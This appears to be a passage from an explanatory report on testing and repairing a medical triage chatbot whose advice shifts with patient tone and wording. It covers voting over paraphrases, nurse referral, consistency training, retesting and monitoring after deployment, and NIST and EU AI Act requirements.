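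Paraphrases that keep the apologetic tone may all lead to the same mistake, while those that remove it are neutral rewrites and can lose the same information.

A majority vote also gives under-triage and over-triage equal weight. Suppose the model recommends emergency care for a true emergency on only 30% of paraphrases. A majority vote over five paraphrases would then recommend it 16% of the time, while a rule that requires only one of the five to recommend it would do so 83% of the time. But if the model wrongly recommends emergency care on 5% of paraphrases for a patient with a minor problem, the one-of-five rule raises that patient's chance of an unnecessary trip to 23%. The team can choose a rule between these extremes using the weights it has already assigned to the two errors.

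### Questions and referral to a person

Asking a clarifying question works well when a patient's tone leaves a fact uncertain. If a patient writes, "I might be a bit breathless, sorry," the assistant can ask whether they can finish a sentence, so that it relies less on the apology to judge severity. But questions delay advice. When a patient already describes an emergency, the assistant should advise them to seek help before it asks any questions, because they may stop reading or become too ill to reply.

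The assistant can also refer borderline cases to a nurse. To find them, the team could look for messages where the recommendation changes between paraphrases or repeated runs. This is probably better than asking the model to rate its confidence, since the Princeton researchers found that most AI agents could not predict which tasks they would fail. But checking for changes misses any case where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

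Referral also takes staff time. If the service receives 10,000 messages a week and refers 10% of them, and each referral takes a nurse five minutes, the nurses need about 83 extra hours a week. If they fall behind, patients in the queue face a delay that the original test did not measure.

Hu and Ramachandran tried a related remedy, changing how confident a model had to be to approve a command rather than refer it to a person. They chose the new cutoff using separate data. For their largest model, this reduced wrong approvals from 46.3% to 19.8% of unsafe commands, but the upper confidence limit was 26.6%, well above the maximum of 16.7%. The model met that maximum, barely, only when they chose the cutoff using the test answers, which is impossible in real use.

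### Training for consistency

Training can address the sensitivity inside the model, usually by using several phrasings of each example. Each phrasing produces a small adjustment to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training, and these adjustments often conflict. In a small Llama model, Sadrieh found that at least two phrasings adjusted 57% of the parameters in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size.

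Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines the adjustments for each parameter in three steps:

1. Discard the smallest adjustments.
2. Find the direction that the majority of the remaining ones favour.
3. Average only the adjustments in that direction.

In two small models, this method and a close variant roughly halved the variation in scores between phrasings of the same example, though accuracy fell slightly in one of the models. The advantage disappeared in two models with eight billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute.

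The method did little to improve results under the worst phrasing, which matter most for a safety limit. Sadrieh also examined six examples on which ordinary training had produced especially inconsistent answers. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every phrasing on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong, even though its flip rate would show an improvement.

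Mixing all the phrasings in training gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but it did not reliably reduce the variation. The phrasings were all task instructions, so it is unclear whether either approach would make a model less sensitive to fear or apology in a prompt. A health service that rents a commercial model may not be able to train it this way.

### Testing the repaired system

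Every remedy changes the system, so the team has to run the whole suite again, including the tones that caused no problems before. Suppose 10% of messages are apologetic and the team adds neutral rewriting to model A. Under-triage of apologetic messages falls from 8% to 3%, but the rewriter sometimes drops a symptom, so under-triage of all other messages rises from 1% to 1.6%. Advice now depends much less on tone, but the total number of under-triaged messages rises slightly, from 170 to 174 per 10,000.

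A remedy that works for one model can harm another. Hu and Ramachandran used a keyword search to pick 20 past messages, then asked a language model to put the most relevant ones first. With a four-billion-parameter model, the share of relevant messages in the top five rose from 44.0% to 48.6%. With an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family, it fell to 39.3%, partly because the larger model more often wrote the message labels incorrectly.

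The team should judge the remedy on cases it set aside while developing it. NAAIMES calls evaluating on the development cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting a model for a test. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for informal experiments, then splitting the rest, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A final set of that size may be too small for a service that needs narrow intervals on the rates of rare errors, so the team should first work out how many final cases it needs.

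### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to one version of the system. If the provider updates the model or the service adds a sentence to the system prompt, the assistant may respond differently to tone. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, even the instruction "be warm and supportive" made some models less accurate.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how a company runs it. Providers often store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). Hu and Ramachandran found that approvals of unsafe commands rose from 41% to 89% in one quantised version of a four-billion-parameter model. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, model version, prompts and all settings along with the scores.

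The team should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Before every planned change, it should run the full suite and apply the original thresholds to the results. Checking only for a statistically significant difference from the old version is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a real increase in harm.

Some changes may happen without notice. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day and checks whether they give materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks, and Full Fact staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

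A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next even if the chatbot hasn't been updated. The change could be due to chance, or to new search results if the chatbot uses the web. Sometimes the correct answer has changed, and Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. A health service can separate some of these causes by running a small set of unchanged cases several times on each test day. If answers vary as much within a day as between days, chance is the likely explanation.

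### Sampling live messages

A fixed test suite cannot show whether patients have started to write differently. In the earlier example, a rise in apologetic messages from 4% to 10% would change which model the service should use. So the team should keep sampling real messages, with privacy protections, and update its estimate of how often each tone occurs.

Clinicians should also review some of the advice. Serious errors are rare, so random sampling is inefficient. At 170 under-triages per 10,000 messages, reviewing 200 conversations would uncover only three or four. The team can find more by oversampling conversations where the assistant recommended little or no care, then weighting the results to estimate the overall rate. Following up with patients would also help, since a conversation may look fine until the clinician learns what happened to the patient.

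This kind of monitoring has no settled method. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They concluded that validated methods and best practices were still at an early stage, and listed how often to monitor among the open questions. Until better guidance exists, the service can at least decide in advance which results would make it return to the previous version or hand triage back to the nurses.

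### Official advice on prompt variation

The most specific official guidance on prompt variation is NIST's AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the Princeton comment, the draft says that differences in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations" that a statistical analysis does not capture. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses and says that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst behaviour.

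The Princeton researchers wanted the guide to go further and recommend that evaluators repeat every task, test equivalent rephrasings and report how severe the failures were. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which AI agents often coped with technical faults but failed when an instruction was worded differently.

The NAAIMES guidance is also not legally binding, but it may influence how outside evaluators work because it comes from a network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

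### Binding duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require systems the Act classes as high-risk to be consistently accurate and robust throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. Developers will also have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

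Article 15 does not mention prompts, paraphrases or tone, and it sets no maximum flip rate. But a developer whose system gives different advice to calm and frightened patients with the same symptoms would probably find it hard to show that the system performs consistently.

The Act's risk management rules are closer to the procedure described here. *Article 9*, in the same European Commission edition, requires developers to test high-risk systems before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", though developers have to choose the thresholds themselves. They must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, consider the effects on vulnerable groups and take account of data collected after launch.

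These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, such systems "may qualify" as high-risk. An assistant that only books routine appointments might fall outside the category.

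The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, which can include medical devices. Some of the Act's requirements may not apply to these products if the existing product law gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it does. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in December, would also simplify the rules for medical devices and change the AI Act's list of product laws. The exact duties for medical software could therefore still change, but the existing medical-device rules apply in the meantime.

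A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly, and then it has to meet all of them. The regulation's explanation of this rule does not specify whether a new underlying model or a rewritten system prompt would count as a significant change, so a service that expects to update its assistant should plan to comply from the start date.
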